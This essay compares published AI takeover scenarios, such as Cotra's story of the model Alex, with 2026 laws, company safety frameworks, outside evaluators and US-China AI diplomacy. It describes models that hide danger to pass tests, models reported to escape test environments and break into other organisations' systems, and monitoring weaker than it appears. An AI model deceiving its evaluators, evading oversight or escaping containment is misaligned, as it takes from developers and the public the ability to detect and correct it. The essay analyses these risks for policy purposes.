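Under the California law, Magma, the company in Cotra's story, would have to publish a framework that covers models "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months it would send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its model, Alex, and a worried employee could go to the attorney general without fear of losing their job. That is more than any outsider gets in the story. But the law helps only if somebody at the company notices the problem, and Alex looks safe at all times, so Magma would report that it was safe and the employee would have nothing to tell the attorney general.

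Reporting deadlines also matter in faster stories. Gwern's model escapes overnight, after a training run far below the 10²⁶ operations at which all three state laws begin to apply. Even if the laws had covered it, a company with 15 days or 72 hours to file a report could file too late for anyone to act on it.

### Fast or slow?

AI improved a great deal while legislators worked. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (QbitAI, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", September 2026). Epoch had revised the problems in between, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the gain is far too large for the revisions to explain.

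New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act a month before the FrontierMath Tier 4 math benchmark came out. By December 2026, AI had solved nearly all of the benchmark, and the law still had not taken effect.

A mathematics score doesn't measure danger, and progress looks sudden on any test that models go from failing to passing. In the same fourteen months, the EU's duties for model developers began and the Commission gained the power to enforce them. California signed its law and brought it into force, New York signed its act and then rewrote it, and Illinois signed the first American law to require outside audits.

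There is a good case that binding rules arrived quickly. These governments acted without a catastrophe forcing them to, whereas in several of the scenarios a disaster came first. The laws also address the central event of a takeover scenario, since California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that these states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will run the same models everywhere.

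The rules have also become stricter from one state to the next. California gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York gave them 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. In 2023, Barnett forecast that rules would tighten as AI improved. He was wrong about the federal government but partly right about the states, although the strictest proposals, including both attempts to ban the release of unreasonably risky models, did not become law.

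Legislators started by requiring disclosure, which is reasonable when they know little about a technology and need information before deciding what to ban. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that incident reports would let the government monitor and respond if dangerous abilities emerged, and that it might need to pass more laws later. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the law covers.

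That plan depends on clear warnings arriving while there is still time to pass another law. In Cotra's story and Christiano's 2021 story, the machines hide the danger until it is too late. Disclosure rules work worst in these cases because they can only pass on what companies know. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for the more hopeful view that warnings will come in time, since models misbehaved visibly before they could do much damage and OpenAI made it public. But OpenAI did so in a blog post, which is also how the European lawmaker who had worked on the AI Act for years found out.

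The claim that no rules would come before a disaster was therefore wrong. The narrower claim that no rule would be able to stop the dangerous project has been right so far in the United States, and in Europe it is right for any model that a company does not release.

Whether the rules came quickly enough depends on how long AI takes to become dangerous. Hobbhahn's scenario runs for decades, and on that schedule a first round of laws within five years leaves plenty of time for more. Kokotajlo's unfinished chapter for 2027 ended in a takeover. If he was right about the date, the first Illinois audits, due in 2028, would come too late.

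## Were the leading companies left to decide for themselves?

No law clearly lets officials halt a dangerous training run, so companies still decide whether to stop one, as they did in the 2022 scenarios. In the clearest example, a single company, Magma, is six months to two years ahead of its nearest rival. It decides how to train its model, when to deploy it and what precautions to take, with no regulator involved.

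The assumption that the company has a lead comes from Karnofsky, and the assumptions about its conduct come from two premises in Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*. The first, "racing forward", is that AI companies aggressively try to train the most powerful and world-changing models they can, without pausing before they reach models that "could defeat all of humanity combined" if inclined to. The second, "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations, but are "not especially vigilant" about a takeover and take only the most basic and obvious steps against it.

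Cotra adopted both premises for the sake of argument, but she was also skeptical that companies would pause. She thought many safety researchers hoped that companies would push on until they reached a danger zone and then become careful. She was "substantially less optimistic" about this, because she expected a race that nobody would feel free to sit out.

She also gave a commercial reason why naive safety might be common. Basic training methods can stop a model from insulting customers or deleting their code, and a company has to fix those problems to sell its models. A company could therefore care sincerely about ethics, solve every problem its customers notice, and still do little to prevent a takeover. She warned that if companies did race, the naive premise might be "effectively accurate".

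### A lead of months

Magma's lead matters because it gives the company time to work on safety before a less careful rival catches up. OpenAI came close to having such a lead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, since Google and Anthropic needed about a year to release models that matched it. Later leads were shorter. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

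By November 2026, no company had a clear lead in public models. Epoch AI's "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026) found that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, although Anthropic's did better on tasks from Epoch's own work. But Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026) that both companies hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones. One of them could therefore have a long lead that outsiders can't see.

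In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky guessed that if AGI arrived in a world much like that of 2021, DeepMind would build it first and somebody else, perhaps Anthropic, would follow within a year. Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies with stolen code would start to get AGI about two years after DeepMind did. He thought the world would end at that stage because one of them would run the system at full power.

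The guess is about AGI, so nobody can check it yet. As a description of the industry, it was half right. Anthropic became a leader, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, has trailed. But OpenAI, which he left out of the sequence, led in 2023.

To maintain the lead, he also wanted DeepMind to let its staff keep results secret without losing pay or promotion. Researchers earn status by publishing, but he thought each publication shortened the time left before AGI. If a company started keeping secrets only when AGI was obviously near, he argued, rivals would already have nearly everything they needed and could catch up in three months.

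Companies did become more secretive, partly to protect their business. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training method, citing both competition and safety. The gaps between public models narrowed anyway. Either the secrecy came too late, as Yudkowsky feared, or good engineers with enough computing power tend to find the same methods.

Karnofsky's Magma can also ease the pressure by making deals with rivals, or even merging with them, so that nobody has to hurry. Real companies have agreed to much less. In the accord they signed with Trump in September 2026, six companies promised to meet regularly and set standards for AI safety. The leading companies therefore have less time than Magma, and no agreement that would give them more.

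### Promises to stop

Companies have promised more restraint than Magma shows. In July 2023 seven of them told the White House they would test new models internally and externally before release and protect the finished models from theft. The testing promise applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and none of the commitments required a company to stop training.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy" it. A company that keeps this promise isn't racing forward in Cotra's sense. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

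Several companies had already begun to publish safety frameworks along these lines. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In each, the company describes levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards it must have in place when a model reaches them.

The weak point of a company's safety policy is that rivals may not wait for safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is reasonable for a single company, since its own caution achieves little if another releases an equally dangerous system. But the rule also builds the competitive pressure that Cotra described into a safety policy.

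### Holding back a product

The best-known case of a company voluntarily holding back a model is Claude Mythos Preview, which is skilled at hacking. Although no law required it to, Anthropic kept the model from general release in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic limited sales of a product that was ahead of the field in at least one respect. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

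This is good evidence against a crude version of the assumption, that companies sell whatever they build as soon as it works. It is much weaker evidence against Cotra's premise, which is about building the model, because Anthropic had already trained Mythos and continued training.

Withholding a model from the public can even make a company more like Magma in Cotra's story, where the danger grows once many copies of Alex start doing research. They could do that without any outside customers. Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

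### The calls to slow down

In 2022, Cotra was not sure what AI executives thought about the risk of takeover. By 2026, many employees of AI companies were publicly asking for a slower pace. On 28 July, more than 1,100 signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar call. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that two things had convinced him. One was the growing use of AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. He thought that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of ability would help researchers make it safer. His plan had three steps:

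1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and companies together control the pace of development.
3. The United States seeks an agreement on AI safety with China, while keeping its limits on chip exports.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, though Hassabis wanted to reassess parts of the plan. The first step is the only one a company can take alone, and it was also the first to happen.

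In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases.

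Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every six months, and such a wait doesn't overlap with other useful work. A wait of two or three months would then stretch each cycle to eight or nine months, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. It would take four to six waits to add up to a year's delay. If models start improving each other faster than that, cycles would get shorter and the same wait would slow progress by a larger fraction.

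*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day speed limit internally, about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. The difference may indicate how much delay a company thinks it can accept on its own.

Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever lost that belief. Four years earlier, Cotra had expected companies to be moved by almost exactly the first reason.

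### What kept accelerating

The companies kept developing AI while their executives called for restraint. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two months after Altman endorsed the call to slow down. Meta launched its strongest models in October. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to let AI act more independently (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The company was also seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

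Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models which could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier now produce most of the big AI companies' code. It is less clear how much this speeds up research. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

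If DeepMind's October measurement is right, companies are racing at roughly the same speed as before, with better tools. Kavukcuoglu's claim, if correct, would mean that the process Amodei wants to limit has already started. Either way, the calls to slow down had produced no visible slowdown by early December.

That doesn't prove Cotra's premise, which requires companies to keep going until a model could defeat humanity. No company is known to have built such a model. A company that reached that point might still pause, but it would first have to recognise that it was there, which depends on how well it understands its own models.

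### More than naive safety

To make Alex safe, Magma's researchers respond to bad behaviour by changing the training data or the rewards, training Alex again, and testing whether the behaviour has gone. Cotra expected this to work for every problem that people can understand and test for. Eventually Alex would pass all of Magma's tests, but it might still be waiting for a chance to seize power.

Leading companies now do more about safety than the fictional company Magma did. They study the internal workings of models, look for deception, and assess the risk that a model might act against them. Anthropic, for example, published a report arguing that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

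METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

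Anthropic's effort isn't naive, because the company looks for the danger that Magma ignores. But its reassurance rests mostly on its models being weak, and it is working to make them stronger. This safety case will stop holding as the models improve, unless the methods improve too.

In Cotra's scenario, Magma easily contains Alex during training and testing, because Alex stays on Magma's own servers and engineers can switch it off. Real companies have also failed at this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed that their models also got out of test environments. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed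 internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

These escapes gave companies a warning that Magma never gets. They also create the problem Cotra described for a case where Magma catches Alex trying to take control. The easy response is to penalise the behaviour and train again, but that may teach the model either to stop or to be more patient, and the two results look the same in a test.

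### Outsiders in the building

Under the accord that followed these incidents, each company should set up four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The companies should also make sure their models don't hack systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

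The third layer differs most from Magma, where nobody outside the company sees anything. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outsiders work inside the company, on different terms.

| Company and assessors | Access | Control over what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with six METR staff | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
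| Anthropic, with its other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Within a scope agreed with each group | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic set out its terms in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), and OpenAI in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026). Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The two groups have similar access, but bank examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can only write a report.

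The arrangement could still make a difference in Cotra's story. An outsider with an employee's access might notice that Alex knows how to pass the tests that reassure Magma, and could tell the public before Magma put Alex to work. METR's October review did something like this for Anthropic's report. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and the same small group now assesses two direct rivals, so much depends on that group's staff, judgement and independence.

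Amodei sees the assessors as an example of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing talent. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. The sequence in 2026 fits this description. Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and by mid-November it had signed four groups.

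Competition can also have the opposite effect. White reports that in the same weeks, Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. Outside scrutiny had increased, but the company still chose who carried it out.

### Would a government take over the project?

Magma, the company in Cotra's scenario, can also decide for itself because nobody seizes it. But Bostrom, writing earlier, thought a government would probably try to nationalise a project that looked close to success.

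*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the fullest forecast, made at a three-hour online workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy assumed that, by the end of 2035, somebody in the United States had built an AI that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They estimated the chance that a government-led project had built it.

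The definition required the government to decide when training started and stopped, and to acquire the finished model. A president who could halt a company's training run but left the model with the company would not meet it.

Participants gave their estimates, read one another's reasons, and then saw how often the government had led the development of 35 earlier American technologies. The organisers sorted these into five groups according to what they had in common with advanced AI:

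| Group of past technologies | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Very expensive projects | 78% |
| Ambitious scientific projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both helpful and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI systems | 23% |

The organisers' statistical tool, with equal weight on each group, gave a 59% chance of a government-led project. After discussion, the participants put the chance at 34% on average, with a range of 11% to 61%. The experts said 40% and the forecasters 28%. The discussion hardly changed their estimates. Some outside forecasts were bolder. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

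The participants thought a government project was fairly likely, but gave only a 4% chance to the case Bostrom described, in which a government nationalises a single company's project midway. Of the other 30 points, 14 went to a consortium of several laboratories, which could mix willing companies with a nationalised one, 9 to a single company that willingly took a government contract, 4 to a government laboratory that did the work from the start, and 3 to a company legally compelled to build the system.

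By December 2026 the government had not taken over a frontier project. Trump came closest to the opposite policy when he told the companies building the technology to police themselves, on the same day that he ordered federal agencies to call it "super intelligence". Workshop participants had predicted that officials with pro-market principles would prefer to leave the work to companies, and had also named tight budgets and a lack of expertise in government as obstacles. But Bostrom expected a government to act once it believed that success was close, and that condition may not have been met yet.

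*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, predicted a softer kind of control than nationalisation, which it dismissed as too clumsy to be realistic. It argued that officials can start by quietly asking to follow a company's progress and, if the company resists, threaten it with export controls on technology with military uses.

This scenario came closest to what happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to take two models offline and the company eventually promised to let officials test future ones. The government didn't decide what Anthropic trained or take the models, but it showed that it could shut off a company's main product without taking ownership or passing a law.

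### Free from whom?

Legally, the leading companies have been almost as free as Magma during training. They now have to publish their frameworks and report some incidents, but they don't need anyone's permission to train. Officials can still act against them abruptly, as they did in June.

The leading companies face more pressure from competitors than Magma does. A company that waits 90 days when its rivals do not can fall behind, and the companies' leaders have repeatedly cited rivals or foreign states as a reason to continue.

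Investors appear in neither Cotra's nor Karnofsky's plot, though they have real power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. Basu reports that in September 2026 Altman delayed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic went ahead with its own sale, using a share structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..." (October 2026). According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

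Customers can push AI companies towards risk as well as away from it. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it lost the federal government as a customer. Anthropic had enough other buyers to afford the loss, but a smaller company might have given in.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company leads by six months to two years (Karnofsky's assumption) | Partly held | OpenAI led by about a year in 2023, and later public leads were shorter |
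| DeepMind builds AGI first (Yudkowsky's guess) | Untested | Nobody agrees that AGI exists |
| Companies race forward without pausing in time (Cotra's assumption) | Untested | They held back products and kept training, but no known model could defeat humanity |
| Everyone feels pressure to get there first (Cotra's forecast) | Held | Executives cite it, and OpenAI's framework allows for it |
| Companies make only a naive safety effort (Cotra's assumption) | Partly held | They look for takeover risk, but METR doubts that the methods would find it |
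| Companies decide without a regulator (assumption in Magma) | Partly held | Laws require disclosure, but companies still decide what to train |
| A government seizes a project close to success (Bostrom's forecast) | Untested | No seizure has happened, and officials may not think success is close |

Competition helps explain why the executives have asked for binding rules, since a rule that binds every company lets each one slow down without losing its place. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out rivals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

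Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since a slower race favours whoever is already ahead, but it fits some of the evidence badly. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have no reason to impose a 14-day wait on itself first, or to give METR enough access to judge the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

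## Did rival states coordinate?

A law that slows American companies does not slow Chinese ones, so most takeover scenarios depend on what rival states do. In Christiano's 2021 story, neither the United States nor China can stop alone. In Gwern's story, an international accord does not prevent the fatal experiment.

### What the scenarios expected

Yudkowsky was the most pessimistic. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, a participant asked whether his outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, and he said technical. He said that even a handful of major governments could not keep somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later" unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The first group would therefore need an AI that was both safe and strong enough to stop the next group, and he thought nobody could make one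 in time.

The participant replied that this sounded like a coordination problem for all of humanity. Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a world with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a civilisation that halted its computing industry and built powerful machines only at one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that.

His one diplomatic suggestion was that security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as a full nuclear launch. He wasn't sure this could work in real life. After Critch warned that gloom can be self-fulfilling, he added in a preface to the published chat that some of the leading developers would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what happens once the technology spreads beyond them.

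Kokotajlo forecast rivalry. In his account, the United States and China are in a full chip battle by 2024, with export controls and tariffs, but this hardly slows hardware progress.

Karnofsky imagined an agency that could police the rivals. The name IAIA is a play on the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. His agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body set up by treaty, and it has four main jobs:

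1. It monitors projects that might soon produce transformative AI. A private version could do this only with the companies' permission.
2. It encourages good safety and security practices and passes on useful information. It has to choose who receives what, because a fact about why a system is dangerous may also help somebody build one.
3. It censures dangerous projects.
4. If somebody seems about to deploy a system that could cause a global catastrophe, it recommends that governments suppress such projects worldwide. With enough legal authority, it could order them to. The means Karnofsky lists include cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force.

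Karnofsky expected the agency's power to come mainly from its reputation, with recommendations so well argued that governments would follow them by default. He also suggested building AI chips with features that would let outsiders monitor their use or even switch them off. He called the IAIA speculative and unlike any existing body, and he assumed for the sake of argument that its staff would act well. The agency was a simplifying assumption, but his plan for a world with several dangerous projects depends heavily on it.

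### The chip battle

On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay within the limits. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, adopted their own controls in 2023.

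Export controls on AI chips are the best-enforced international measures on AI so far. Sellers who break them can go to prison, and officials can check where a shipment ends up, although smugglers have got chips through. The states that coordinated on these controls were allies acting against a rival.

The United States then began to bargain with its export controls. In 2025 Trump stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and allowed them again three months later. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusing such sales with case-by-case review. Meanwhile, Beijing discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chips.

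Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's flight to Beijing in May 2026 during a refuelling stop in Alaska, according to an account from Fudan University. By November relations had worsened again, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains.

Kokotajlo correctly predicted the controls and the tariffs, but he dated the start two years too late and did not mention the later loosening. His remark that the battle would hardly slow progress is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, but that is a convenient belief for them.

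After four years of American effort, the best Chinese models trail the American ones by some months. That is within the three months to two years that Yudkowsky gave for the next builder to catch up.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

| Meeting | What governments agreed | Who agreed | Binding? | Can anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI may cause catastrophic harm, and they will study the risks together | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | There is no specific duty to check |
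| Geneva, May 2024 | To exchange views; they issued no joint text | US and China | No | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To work out thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No | Yes, by whether thresholds appear |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi | No | No, since neither can inspect the other's command systems |
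| Paris, February 2025 | Principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China, without the US or Britain | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation, mostly on spreading AI's benefits | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | US and China, in separate texts | No | Only whether officials meet, and not what they leave out |
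| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary | Trump and Xi, with nothing signed | No | No |

The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to the subject of the takeover scenarios. Its signatories, including China, wrote that substantial risks might arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed with companies on testing new models.

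At Seoul, ministers went further and agreed to identify the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without mitigation. Their examples included a model evading human oversight and copying itself without permission. China took part in the meeting but didn't sign. The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but governments agreed on no thresholds there. The only thresholds to come out of Seoul are therefore those in the companies' own promises.

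At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration. The United States objected to heavy regulation, while Britain complained that the text was vague on global governance and didn't adequately address national security.

A year later in New Delhi, the Indian hosts got the United States to sign a declaration that required very little of any signatory. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." It is hard to see the US signature as a step towards an IAIA.

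### Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, matter more for the scenarios than the big summits do, and they began badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that the Americans sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted to politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to the two sides' different aims. China treated the talks as part of a steadier relationship, much like its earlier climate dialogues with Washington, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

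Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Such control could prevent the outcome in Critch's Flash War, where a malfunction sets off automated retaliation. A person who has to approve a launch can doubt the alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a satellite system wrongly reported American missiles.

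But MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his restraint depend on the other's. Each thought restraint was wise anyway, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. The Lima statement may have reassured both governments, but it isn't evidence that either would give something up for the other's sake.

The dialogue lapsed until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview the turning point. In May, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

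*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on 4 September that the two countries planned the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. The two governments then published separate accounts of the results, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. In both, the governments create a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

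The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported the White House's announcement that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version still calls it AI. More seriously, neither version's sentence about the channel defines an incident, so each government can decide what to report. If OpenAI's models broke into a Chinese company, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing but would have no duty to do so.

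CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The U.S. and Chinese militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026).

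### The agreement that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026). According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account contains nothing about military decisions. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not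 specify which, according to Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026).

The same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did put their names to a "Declaration toward Peace". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

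Bessent's wording is broader than the Lima statement because it covers all military decisions, not just nuclear ones. It is also weaker, because an officer who spends ten seconds approving a machine-generated list of targets is "involved" but has little control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Until one of them does, outsiders can't tell whether either army has broken the arrangement.

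### The IAIA, function by function

| Job of the IAIA | Closest equivalent in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor projects | The EU and California collect some reports, and British and American institutes test models by agreement with companies | Any view across the US–China border |
| Spread good practice | A network of national safety institutes, founded in November 2024 | China, which isn't a member |
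| Share protective information with careful developers | Anthropic's Project Glasswing, with 150 organisations in 15 countries | A neutral body to choose the members, none of which is Chinese |
| Censure dangerous projects | Public reviews by METR, and warnings from the European Commission | An international body that can speak for rival states |
| Recommend that governments suppress a project | Nothing | Everything |

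Governments have some powers close to those in the last row, but each uses them alone. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline for eighteen days in June, and the European Commission can order a recall from the EU market. Neither can inspect a laboratory in the other's territory, let alone one in Beijing or Shanghai.

The real IAEA would also fail the last test. Its inspectors check nuclear material under agreements with each state. If a state cheats, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions, but the agency can't close a reactor. Karnofsky's version also relies on governments to do the suppressing, so the more important gap is the one in the table's first row. Nobody has the right to inspect a rival's most advanced project, so nobody could make a well-founded recommendation about it.

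The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members assess published research, and it has no inspectors. The United States opposed the panel. One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets governments exempt their national security work.

Few people close to the US–China talks are asking for an IAIA. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to compare testing methods without bargaining, signing a treaty or setting shared norms, and they would give any later global forum no regulatory role. Chris McGuire, who worked for the Biden administration, would go further and seek agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo proposes shared red lines for matters such as cyberattacks and stolen models.

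The modest plan is more likely to survive a tariff dispute, but it can work only if both sides have offices that act on what they are told. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through, the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process".

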